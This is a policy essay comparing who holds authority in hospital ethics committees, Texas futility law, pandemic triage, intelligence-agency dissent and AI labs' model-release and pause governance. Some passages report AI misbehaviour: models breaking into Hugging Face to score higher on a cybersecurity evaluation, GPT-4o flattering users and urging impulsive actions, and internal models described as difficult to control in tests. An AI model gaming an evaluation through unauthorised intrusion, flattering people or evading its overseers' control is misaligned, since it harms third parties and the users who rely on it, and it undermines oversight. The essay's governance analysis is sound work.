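Schneiderman and colleagues called the treatment of patients who later died "nonbeneficial". *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) used a similar definition. Doctors can't apply it during treatment because they don't yet know which patients will die. A shorter stay may mean that the family accepted the truth sooner, or that they gave in. As Dr. Brody, an ethics committee member, told American Medical News (2008), testing consultants assumes that somebody has "a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution".

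Later evidence is broadly similar. A 2022 review of reviews, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, reports that ethics consultations shortened intensive care stays by about 1.2 days and did not affect mortality. Advice can also change decisions without binding anyone. In one study summarised in *Clinical ethics consultations*, consultations changed the patient's care in at least half of the cases about an adult's competence to refuse treatment or decisions made for an incompetent adult.

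All of this evidence compares advice with no advice. Schneiderman and colleagues did not test a binding committee, so their trial supports consulting one in a dispute but does not support letting it decide.

### Who gives the advice

The national surveys are a reason to be cautious about giving these committees more power. Fox and colleagues found that only 8% of people doing consultations had completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics. About 40% had learned under the supervision of an experienced colleague, and another 41% had taught themselves. These figures had barely changed since Fox's survey in 2000, despite years of efforts to raise standards.

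Only 19% of hospitals formally evaluated their consultations, down from 28% in 2000. About a quarter of those that described their evaluation relied entirely on the committee discussing its own past cases, and 14% mentioned a review by an outside expert. Actual practice may be worse, since the person most involved in each service answered from memory.

Many committees also get little practice. The median service handled three cases a year, with a median of one at hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 32 at those with 500 or more. If a small AI company set up a committee for police referrals, its members could likewise see so few cases that they half forget the procedure between them.

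### When a committee can end treatment in Texas

Since 1999, the Texas Advance Directives Act has allowed a hospital to stop life-sustaining treatment that a family wants if both the treating doctor and the hospital's ethics or medical committee consider it medically inappropriate. The committee approves or rejects the doctor's decision but cannot order the doctor to stop treatment. Its approval helps protect the doctor from lawsuits. But the family cannot overrule the committee, so its decision is binding on them.

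Texas revised the process in 2023. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), it covers only patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions, and it has these steps:

1. The committee reviews the doctor's refusal to continue treatment. The doctor cannot sit on the committee, and treatment continues during the review.
2. The hospital gives the person responsible for the patient's decisions at least seven days' written notice of the meeting. Staff start looking for another doctor or hospital willing to treat the patient.
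3. That person can attend with close relatives and up to four others, including a lawyer, and argue for treatment. The family and the treating staff must stay out while the committee deliberates.
4. The committee issues a written decision with its reasons. It has to consider five factors, such as whether treatment would cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, and it may not judge the patient's quality of life.
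5. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days while the search goes on. The 25 days start later if the patient first needs a breathing or feeding tube to make a transfer possible.
6. If nobody accepts the patient, the hospital may withdraw treatment. It must continue pain relief and, in most cases, feeding by tube.

The old law required only 48 hours' notice of the meeting and 10 days of treatment after the decision, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). The extra 15 days to find another hospital matter more than the longer notice, which probably changed little because, by one count, hospitals were already giving families nearly eight days' notice on average.

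A family can ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only if another provider will probably be found. The Act does not let the judge use this request to review the committee's decision. Critics also object that the committee works for the hospital. In the case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung problems, 19 of the committee's 22 members were hospital employees. In 2019, the committee agreed with her doctors that treatment should end. Her mother sued, and an appeals court ruled that the process had not given her a fair enough hearing. Tinslee went home on a portable ventilator in April 2022.

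The appeal that saved her succeeded because a court was willing to look beyond the narrow question in the Act. Her case is therefore good evidence for having an appeal that can examine the decision itself. One survivor doesn't show that Texas committees are usually wrong, though, and doctors had reason to believe that her treatment was hurting her.

The Act's supporters include Texas Alliance for Life, an anti-abortion group that helped draft it. They can argue that doctors and nurses should not have to keep inflicting painful treatment they believe cannot help, and that a family is better off with notice, a hearing and written reasons than with a single doctor's refusal. The Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* also praises the 2023 revision for strengthening patients' rights and protecting staff.

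Hospitals have been reluctant to use the power. They reported 256 disputes in a survey covering the law's first five years. They withdrew treatment in 33 and continued it in 45 others even though the committee had sided with the doctor.

The 2023 law made hospitals report every case to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports between September and December 2023. Hospitals have 180 days to file, so some cases from those months could have been reported later, but Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) says later reports also show almost no use of the process. The blog suggests that hospitals may be settling disputes through better communication, or failing to report them. Families may also be giving up because they expect to lose, or doctors because the process is slow and brings bad publicity. If families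 are giving up, the committee's power affects cases it never hears, and a count of its decisions would miss them.

### Pandemic triage teams

When hospitals feared running out of ventilators in 2020, many wrote plans that took the decision about who would get one away from the treating doctors. Doctors owe loyalty to their own patients and can't fairly compare them with other doctors' patients. The University of Pittsburgh's model policy gave the decision to a triage officer, an experienced doctor with no role in the patients' care, supported by a small team. The officer ranked patients with a scoring system based mainly on their chances of survival, and the treating doctors had to accept the result.

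The policy also allowed appeals, but nobody could win one by objecting to the rules themselves. A patient who was refused a ventilator at the outset could argue only that the team had misapplied the rules. If the team wanted to take a ventilator away from a patient already using it, the grounds for appeal were wider, and a separate committee of at least three people decided the appeal by majority vote.

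Few American hospitals formally denied anyone a ventilator under such a plan, so there is little evidence about how well the teams would have worked. The design is still useful because it separates writing the rule, which hospitals could do in advance and in public, from applying it to one patient in a hurry.

### What an AI company can copy

An on-call committee could work for ordinary police referrals. The Irvine service's usual 24 hours matches the deadline suggested above for an ordinary case, but is far too slow for an urgent one. Volume would be the difficulty at OpenAI, where more than 200 referrals a quarter means over two a day. A committee that read them all would see as many cases in two days as the median hospital service sees in a year, so it should probably take only those on which the two investigators disagree. A hospital can require staff to consult the committee in certain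 situations, a practice examined in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, and still leave the doctor free to reject the advice. A company could do the same with disputed referrals.

A company could also keep some people with a stake in the decision off the committee. Texas excludes the treating doctor, and a company could exclude the investigators who read the file and anyone responsible for sales or publicity. But the members would still work for the company, just as 19 of the 22 members in Tinslee Lewis's case worked for the hospital. Outside members would help, if the company can get them the file quickly and bind them to secrecy.

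Written reasons take little effort to write, and they are useful even if only the company's staff read them at first. A committee that has to explain why a threat is not credible may notice that its real objection is that the user hasn't named a date. In Texas, the reasons go to the family. A company could hardly send them to a suspected attacker, but it could later give them to a court or regulator.

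The user's absence is the biggest difference from a hospital. The patient's family can attend the Texas meeting, correct a mistake and bring a lawyer. A flagged user usually doesn't know there is a case, so they can't tell the committee that, for example, a threatening passage is from a screenplay. The possible victim is absent too. Hospitals don't always involve the patient or family as they should. Only 25% of the services in Fox and colleagues' survey had to notify them before a consultation, though 70% often or always spoke to them individually.

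A company could ask one committee member to look for innocent explanations and another to argue for the person under threat. Neither would know what the user meant, but each could spot gaps in the file. Either could also appeal the decision, which nobody outside the company would otherwise know to do. The appeal has to come before the referral, and it should go to people who took no part in the first decision.

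Doctors have licences and professional duties. A doctor who follows terrible advice from an ethics committee can still lose their licence, and one who rejects good advice may have to explain why to a medical board. Most investigators at an AI company have no such licence, and their main obligations are to their employer, so advice is easier to ignore there. One remedy is to require the decision-maker to respond to the committee's advice in writing and give reasons for rejecting any of it.

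Another advantage of the Texas process is that treatment continues while the committee meets, so the patient stays alive and a slow committee does limited harm, apart from any pain the treatment causes. A company has no equally safe way to wait while it decides how to respond to a threat of violence.

### Which decisions suit which kind of committee

Giving a committee binding power makes most sense when the decision can wait and the person who would otherwise make it has a stake in the outcome. Medical research meets both conditions. Most police referrals don't, because the head of investigations has no obvious stake in the outcome. It seems right to send disputed referrals to an advisory committee and to decide urgent ones without a committee.

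An executive who wants to stop a referral, by contrast, has an interest in protecting the company's reputation. If a company lets executives intervene at all, a committee with binding authority should have to agree first.

A binding committee is also well suited to setting the threshold, because deciding how many false alarms to accept to prevent one attack is a question of values, affects every user, and isn't urgent.

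| Decision | Committee's role | If it doesn't answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | None | Does not apply: the investigator on duty decides |
| Ordinary referral on which the two investigators disagree | Advises the head of investigations | The head decides without the advice |
| An executive's request to stop a referral that the head has approved | Binding | The referral goes ahead |
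| A change to the referral threshold | Binding | The old threshold stays, and the board has to explain the delay |

American research boards must have at least one member from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. A committee that sets the threshold should have a majority of outsiders, since the company's employees suffer almost none of the harm from a missed threat or a false alarm. It would need members who understand police work and violence, and others who can speak for users likely to suffer from a false alarm, such as people with serious mental illness. Seattle's seven members chose between strangers without published criteria, but a company's committee should publish its threshold and the reasons for it.

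## Assigning authority to release, withdraw or pause a model

A chief executive deciding whether to launch a model has a much larger stake in the decision than an investigator deciding whether to call the police, because delay costs the company revenue and may let a competitor catch up. A launch can also nearly always wait another week. A binding committee makes the most sense under those conditions, yet at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive makes the final decision, either alone or with one colleague.

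### Who decides at each company

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals with severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Staff test a new model for these abilities and write a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report explaining how OpenAI will prevent the harm.

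The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. SAG can recommend a launch, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can reject SAG's advice.

SAG has little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can also decide without SAG, which cannot "filibuster" a launch by refusing to finish its review. SAG does make the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

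OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

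OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, leaves this arrangement in place. It adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the next version may assign authority differently.

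Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The RSO also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model.

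After approving a report, the two must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic created to elect some of its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. OpenAI's leadership can weaken safeguards on similar grounds, without first asking its board, after another company releases a dangerous model that lacks comparable protection. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

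Anthropic's stricter rule may take effect too late. A Risk Report covers models that are already in use, and a new release doesn't require a new report. If the new model is significantly more capable, Anthropic has to publish a separate risk analysis, but the policy does not clearly require the board and the Trust to approve it. They could reject a Risk Report months after the public started using a model it covers.

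Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published less detail about their rules. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can be generally released only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Either company may have changed its procedure since.

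| Company | Who prepares the case | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and design its safeguards | SAG | The chief executive or a designated person | The board; the SSC can also halt a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the RSO; also the board and the Trust if the case depends heavily on other companies' risks | Not specified, though the board has its ordinary power over the chief executive |
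| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | Not specified | A corporate governance body | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | The same staff, through a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified |

### Blocking a release from below

Under OpenAI's published rules, nobody below the chief executive can block a release unless the chief executive has delegated the decision to them. Google DeepMind's governance bodies can formally block one, but Google has not said whether a more senior executive could overrule them.

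If a plan needs approval from both Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the RSO can probably stop it by refusing. But Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and it does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses, the refusal may only delay the plan.

In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder can probably refuse a chief executive more safely than an ordinary employee could, but presumably also owns a valuable stake in the company, and so has a financial interest in the decisions he makes in this role.

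The rules on telling the board about dissent differ more sharply. Anthropic must send the board the internal feedback on every Risk Report, including any objections in it, although the board receives them only after the decision. OpenAI must document SAG's reasoning, and the SSC can ask for it. But leadership has no duty to tell the committee that it has rejected SAG's advice, so the committee has to know when to ask. (Both companies also let staff report breaches of the rules, which is a separate matter from disagreeing with a decision that followed them.)

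OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence to its framework that requires leadership to notify the SSC before launching a model against SAG's advice. The chief executive would still make the final decision, but the committee could use its existing powers before the launch.

### Automatic stops

A company can also limit its executives by writing down in advance when it must stop development. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any tracked area, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

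OpenAI reached that point in 2026. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on September 1. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

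OpenAI was therefore revising its rules just as the strictest of them was about to apply, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The stop is still weak, because SAG only recommends changes to the framework. Leadership decides on them, so the people the stop constrains also set the conditions for lifting it.

The company did pause at least once that summer. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause is evidence that OpenAI's leadership will stop after a frightening incident, but it doesn't show that SAG or the framework could have made them stop before one.

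SAG also depends on the staff who test the models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Whether or not the report is accurate, a company can weaken an advisory group without changing the group's formal powers by breaking up the team that supplies its evidence.

Anthropic has moved away from automatic stops. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when it has a clear lead. The other is when it has strong evidence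 that all its competitors with such models have strong protections, and has not yet matched those protections.

In other cases Anthropic has promised to strongly consider pausing, but it doesn't have to pause. The argument about careless competitors is serious, but accepting it means that fewer decisions follow from a rule, so the judgement of the chief executive and the RSO matters more.

### The GPT-4o launch and rollback

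On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

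Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so they had only their impression to weigh against the good scores. The company considered holding the update back but launched it because of the positive signs from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

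The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days before the launch, but the framework would probably not have prevented this. Sycophancy isn't one of its tracked risks, and SAG has no obvious reason to review an update that makes a model more flattering without giving it dangerous new abilities. Most launches that go wrong will probably be of this kind, because ordinary product changes are far more common than models with such abilities. A company also needs to decide who can stop launches like these.

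OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. That was the right lesson, but OpenAI did not say who would have the authority to block a launch. It also did not name the person who had decided to launch, so outsiders can't tell whether that person heard the testers' doubts directly or read them as one line in a summary of good results.

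If several experienced testers agree that something seems off, they should be able to delay a release briefly while someone tries to turn their impression into a test. Individual testers should not have a veto, because such vague impressions will often be wrong. In April 2025, a few days might have been enough to write prompts that invited flattery and compare the old model's answers with the new one's.

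### Anthropic's delay and pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that calls for legislation to slow AI development and announces several measures Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Some news coverage confused two of these measures: a six-week delay in training a model that does not exist yet, and a pause in model releases that has no end date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the release pause without confusing it with the training delay.

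| Measure | Stated purpose | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining the next model (pretraining is the long first stage of training) | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | In January, after at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | To improve the classifiers that detect misuse | When Anthropic considers the classifiers good enough |
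| Limits on staff use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | Not stated |
| A wait before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models | To try out a speed limit on AI that improves AI | 14 days after training |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

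The passage about the delay begins "We recently decided" and does not name who made the decision. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and the RSO have the authority to order all these measures and could presumably end them too. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve an early end to a voluntary pause. The board could intervene, and the Trust helps choose the board's members, but a determined chief executive could restart training before either body had met.

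Announcing the pause publicly makes it somewhat harder to break in secret. If Anthropic quietly started training in December, an employee might reveal it, and Amodei would look dishonest. One reader on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the delay was real, since a company that has just finished pretraining a model might spend the next few weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would invite whistleblowing. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither reader can check whether the pause is real. The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic, from organisations including METR and SecureBio, could probably check, provided their access covers training schedules.

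Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the pause, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One morning's share price is poor evidence that pausing a release does no financial harm, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating that weekend. Investors might react much less well to a delay that lasted a year or let a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

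The 14-day wait is the most useful precedent because it applies to every model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026), so nobody has to win an argument for it each time. But it is an experiment, and it lasts less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for everyone. He presumably thinks the longer wait is safer but too costly for one company to adopt alone.

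Amodei wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and everything Anthropic announced that day relies on developers doing so voluntarily.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, says developers, including OpenAI itself, should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a long-term goal and is still working out the details. Such documentation will stop a training run only if someone with the power to reject it reads it before the run continues.

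### Employees who doubt that the models are safe to release

Six days before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a deeper disagreement inside the two companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

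Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

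The article shows that some people close to the work have these doubts, but not how common the doubts are. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. An executive who is told that the tests went well should also be told that some of the people who ran them would not release the model.

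Anthropic's reply also raises the problem of who approves internal use. If a company keeps a model for its own staff, there may be no launch meeting, and the model can spread one team at a time. Yet a model that researchers can't control may do its worst damage on the company's own computers, as the Hugging Face breach suggests. OpenAI's framework covers some systems that only its staff use. Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks. Someone should have to approve wide internal use beforehand, as with a public release.

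### Executive authority or an independent veto

One argument for leaving the decision to the chief executive is that few other people see all of a launch's effects on security, customers, relations with governments and the company's competitive position. A chief executive can also act within minutes, and everyone knows who is responsible. Amodei's strategy depends on weighing such wider effects. He argues that a careful company can get the rest of the industry to adopt better practices and has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the race. A safety committee that looked only at one model's test results would miss that trade-off.

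These advantages are smaller than they look. Speed matters when withdrawing a model that is doing harm, but rarely when launching one. Executives get much of their information from subordinates, who may soften bad news, and a committee could review the same information. Responsibility helps only if somebody can hold the executive to account. Investors can do that when a launch loses money, but people harmed by a model usually have to sue.

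The argument for an independent veto is that commercial pressure can bias even an honest chief executive without their noticing. Delaying a launch hurts the company immediately, while the harm from launching too early may never happen, or may fall on people outside the company. The risk of bias is greatest when the evidence is as thin as the GPT-4o testers' unease. Someone whose pay and career don't depend on the launch is better placed to take that evidence seriously.

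But a veto holder has a bias too, and may block too many models. Everyone will remember an approved model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the lost benefits of a good model that was blocked. If only one company has such a veto, a less careful competitor may gain from it. Independent overseers also tend to know less, since directors who meet a few times a year have to rely on the executives they are supposed to check.

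A temporary veto would give the head of safety time to investigate a model without the power to block it indefinitely. The head of safety could hold a launch for 14 days by giving written reasons, and only a board committee could lift the hold early or extend it. If the committee did nothing, the decision would return to the chief executive. The chief executive could not ignore an objection without the board hearing of it. The board should also have to approve any decision to dismiss the head of safety, because otherwise the chief executive could end a hold by firing them.

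Withdrawing or pausing a model should be easier than releasing one. Any of several people, including the engineer on call, should be able to switch a hosted model back to its previous version, and restoring the new version should require the same approval as a launch. The company would sometimes withdraw a good model by mistake, which is annoying for customers and dangerous for any hospital or emergency service that relies on the model, so the previous version should always be ready to take over.

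### Why a company cannot recall released weights

The models behind ChatGPT stay on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can withdraw one by loading different weights onto those computers. The next answer a user receives then comes from the replacement. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode this way within days, although it could not take back advice that people had already followed.

When a company publishes a model's weights, people can download the model and run it on their own machines without contacting the company again, even if the company later deletes the original or changes the licence. The company also loses most of its other safeguards. It can't watch for misuse or ban anyone, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, releasing the weights of an existing model can require a new safety review, and testers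 should consider what someone could do by retraining it.

A simple calculation shows how much this should affect the decision. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of containing a serious flaw, and a two-week hold has a chance *d* of revealing it. Let *L* be the total harm if the flawed model stayed in use for good, *s* the share of that harm that would happen before the company could withdraw it, and *C* the cost of the hold. The hold is worthwhile if

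*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw, a hold has a 50% chance of finding it, and the flaw could cause total harm 1,000 times the cost of the hold. If the company hosts the model and would withdraw it after 2% of that harm, the hold prevents an expected loss of half its cost, so it is not worthwhile. If the company publishes the weights, nearly all the harm would occur, and the same hold prevents an expected loss of about 25 times its cost.

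Hosting doesn't always make *s* small. A flattering chatbot does harm gradually over millions of conversations, so withdrawing it after four days prevents most of the damage. A model that helps one person make a biological weapon could do nearly all its harm in an afternoon, before anyone noticed. For that kind of risk, a company should treat a hosted launch almost as cautiously as a release of weights.

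The chief executive should not be able to publish a frontier model's weights without the full board's approval. The board should decide only after outside experts have tried to remove the safeguards, and if it gives no answer, the weights should not be released. Theft has the same result as publication, but without anyone at the company approving it. Because a finished model can already be stolen, there is good reason to settle security before training begins, as Anthropic said it was doing with its six-week delay.

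## How intelligence agencies register dissent

The people who lose an argument over a model launch or a police referral may still be right. American intelligence agencies have detailed rules for telling readers of an assessment that some analysts reject its conclusions. Under an older version of those rules, the State Department's analysts wrote in 2002 that they doubted Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the government still went to war.

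The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, among them the CIA and a small bureau inside the State Department. A Director of National Intelligence has overseen them since 2005 through a headquarters called ODNI. When the president or Congress wants the agencies' joint view of a major question, the Director's National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, produces a National Intelligence Estimate.

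### Dissenting notes in an estimate

One or more analysts draft the estimate, and senior officials from all the agencies review it. The heads of the relevant agencies then consider it with the Director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. An agency that still disagrees can state its view in the text or in a "footnote", which may run to several paragraphs.

The Congressional Research Service quotes a legal requirement for the National Intelligence Council to include dissenting views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The current law, in the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, has no such condition, so the Council has less discretion to omit an awkward objection.

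Only agencies can formally dissent from an intelligence estimate. A CIA analyst who thinks the CIA is wrong has to persuade the agency's leaders, and if they aren't persuaded, the estimate will show the CIA as agreeing. Under a similar rule, an AI company would record that its legal department objected to a referral, but not that three of its twelve investigators did.

### Likelihood, confidence and alternatives

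An analyst can also express doubt without rejecting the main conclusion. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, requires analysts to explain how uncertain their major judgements are. If they describe a probability in words, they must use one of two sets of terms with fixed meanings.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
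| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

An AI company could define "credible" in the same way, but it would need finer divisions at the bottom of the scale. Half of the referral thresholds calculated earlier are below 1%, and the directive has no term for probabilities that low.

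Confidence is separate from probability and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. A reviewer who has seen three messages and one who has seen three months of them might both estimate a 5% chance of violence, the first with low confidence and the second with high. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Knowing that confidence is low helps a decision-maker because it suggests that another day's work could change the estimate.

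Under the directive, analysts should also assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. They should name the signs that would make each alternative more likely. If two agencies reach significantly different judgements, analysts must tell the officials who use their work about the difference.

Section 1017 of the U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "red-team analysis", which assigns a separate group to challenge an assessment's conclusions. The agencies only have to do this "as appropriate", however, so they may never do it for an assessment that everyone finds convincing.

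### The analytic ombudsman

Section 1020 of the 2004 Act requires the Director to name someone at ODNI whom its analysts can consult about political pressure, bias or poor analysis, for example if they believe a manager has changed a judgement to please the White House. This ombudsman can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations or open an inquiry. ICD 203 extends the service to analysts at other agencies, but they must first use their own agency's procedures unless they think those procedures will not keep their names confidential.

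The ombudsman holds no other job at ODNI and normally keeps complaints confidential, except when they reveal crimes or serious misconduct. The chain of command is the weak point, because the ombudsman reports to a deputy of the Director. An analyst who complains about pressure from the Director is therefore complaining to the Director's own staff.

The Act separately requires regular reviews of finished assessments by someone who had no part in producing them. These reviews can improve later work, but they come after officials have received the assessments and perhaps acted on them.

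| Device | Who may use it | Who must read or answer it | Can it stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting note | An agency that disagrees with an estimate | Nobody, although everyone who receives the full estimate has it | No |
| Likelihood and confidence | Every analyst, as a duty | Nobody, although later reviewers may check them | No |
| Alternative analysis | The authors of an assessment, or a red team that managers set up | Nobody outside the agencies | No |
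| Ombudsman | Any analyst, usually after trying their own agency | The ombudsman, who can only recommend changes | No |

None of these ways of registering dissent can stop a policy. That is reasonable, since elected officials are supposed to make policy and intelligence agencies are supposed to inform it, but it is less obvious why nobody has to respond to a dissent.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

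In September 2002, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before voting on whether to authorise a war. Estimates often take months, but the National Intelligence Council finished this one, which ran to more than 90 pages, in about three weeks. Most agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody intervened.

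Much of the nuclear case depended on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that purpose and probably meant for artillery rockets. It still agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

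The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and went further, arguing that the remaining evidence did not amount to a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

| Question | Most agencies | Energy Department | INR | What investigators found after the invasion |
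|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Yes | Yes | The evidence was inadequate | No |
| Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No, they were for rockets |
| Did Iraq have chemical and biological weapons? | Yes | No dissent | No dissent | No stockpiles, only some old munitions |

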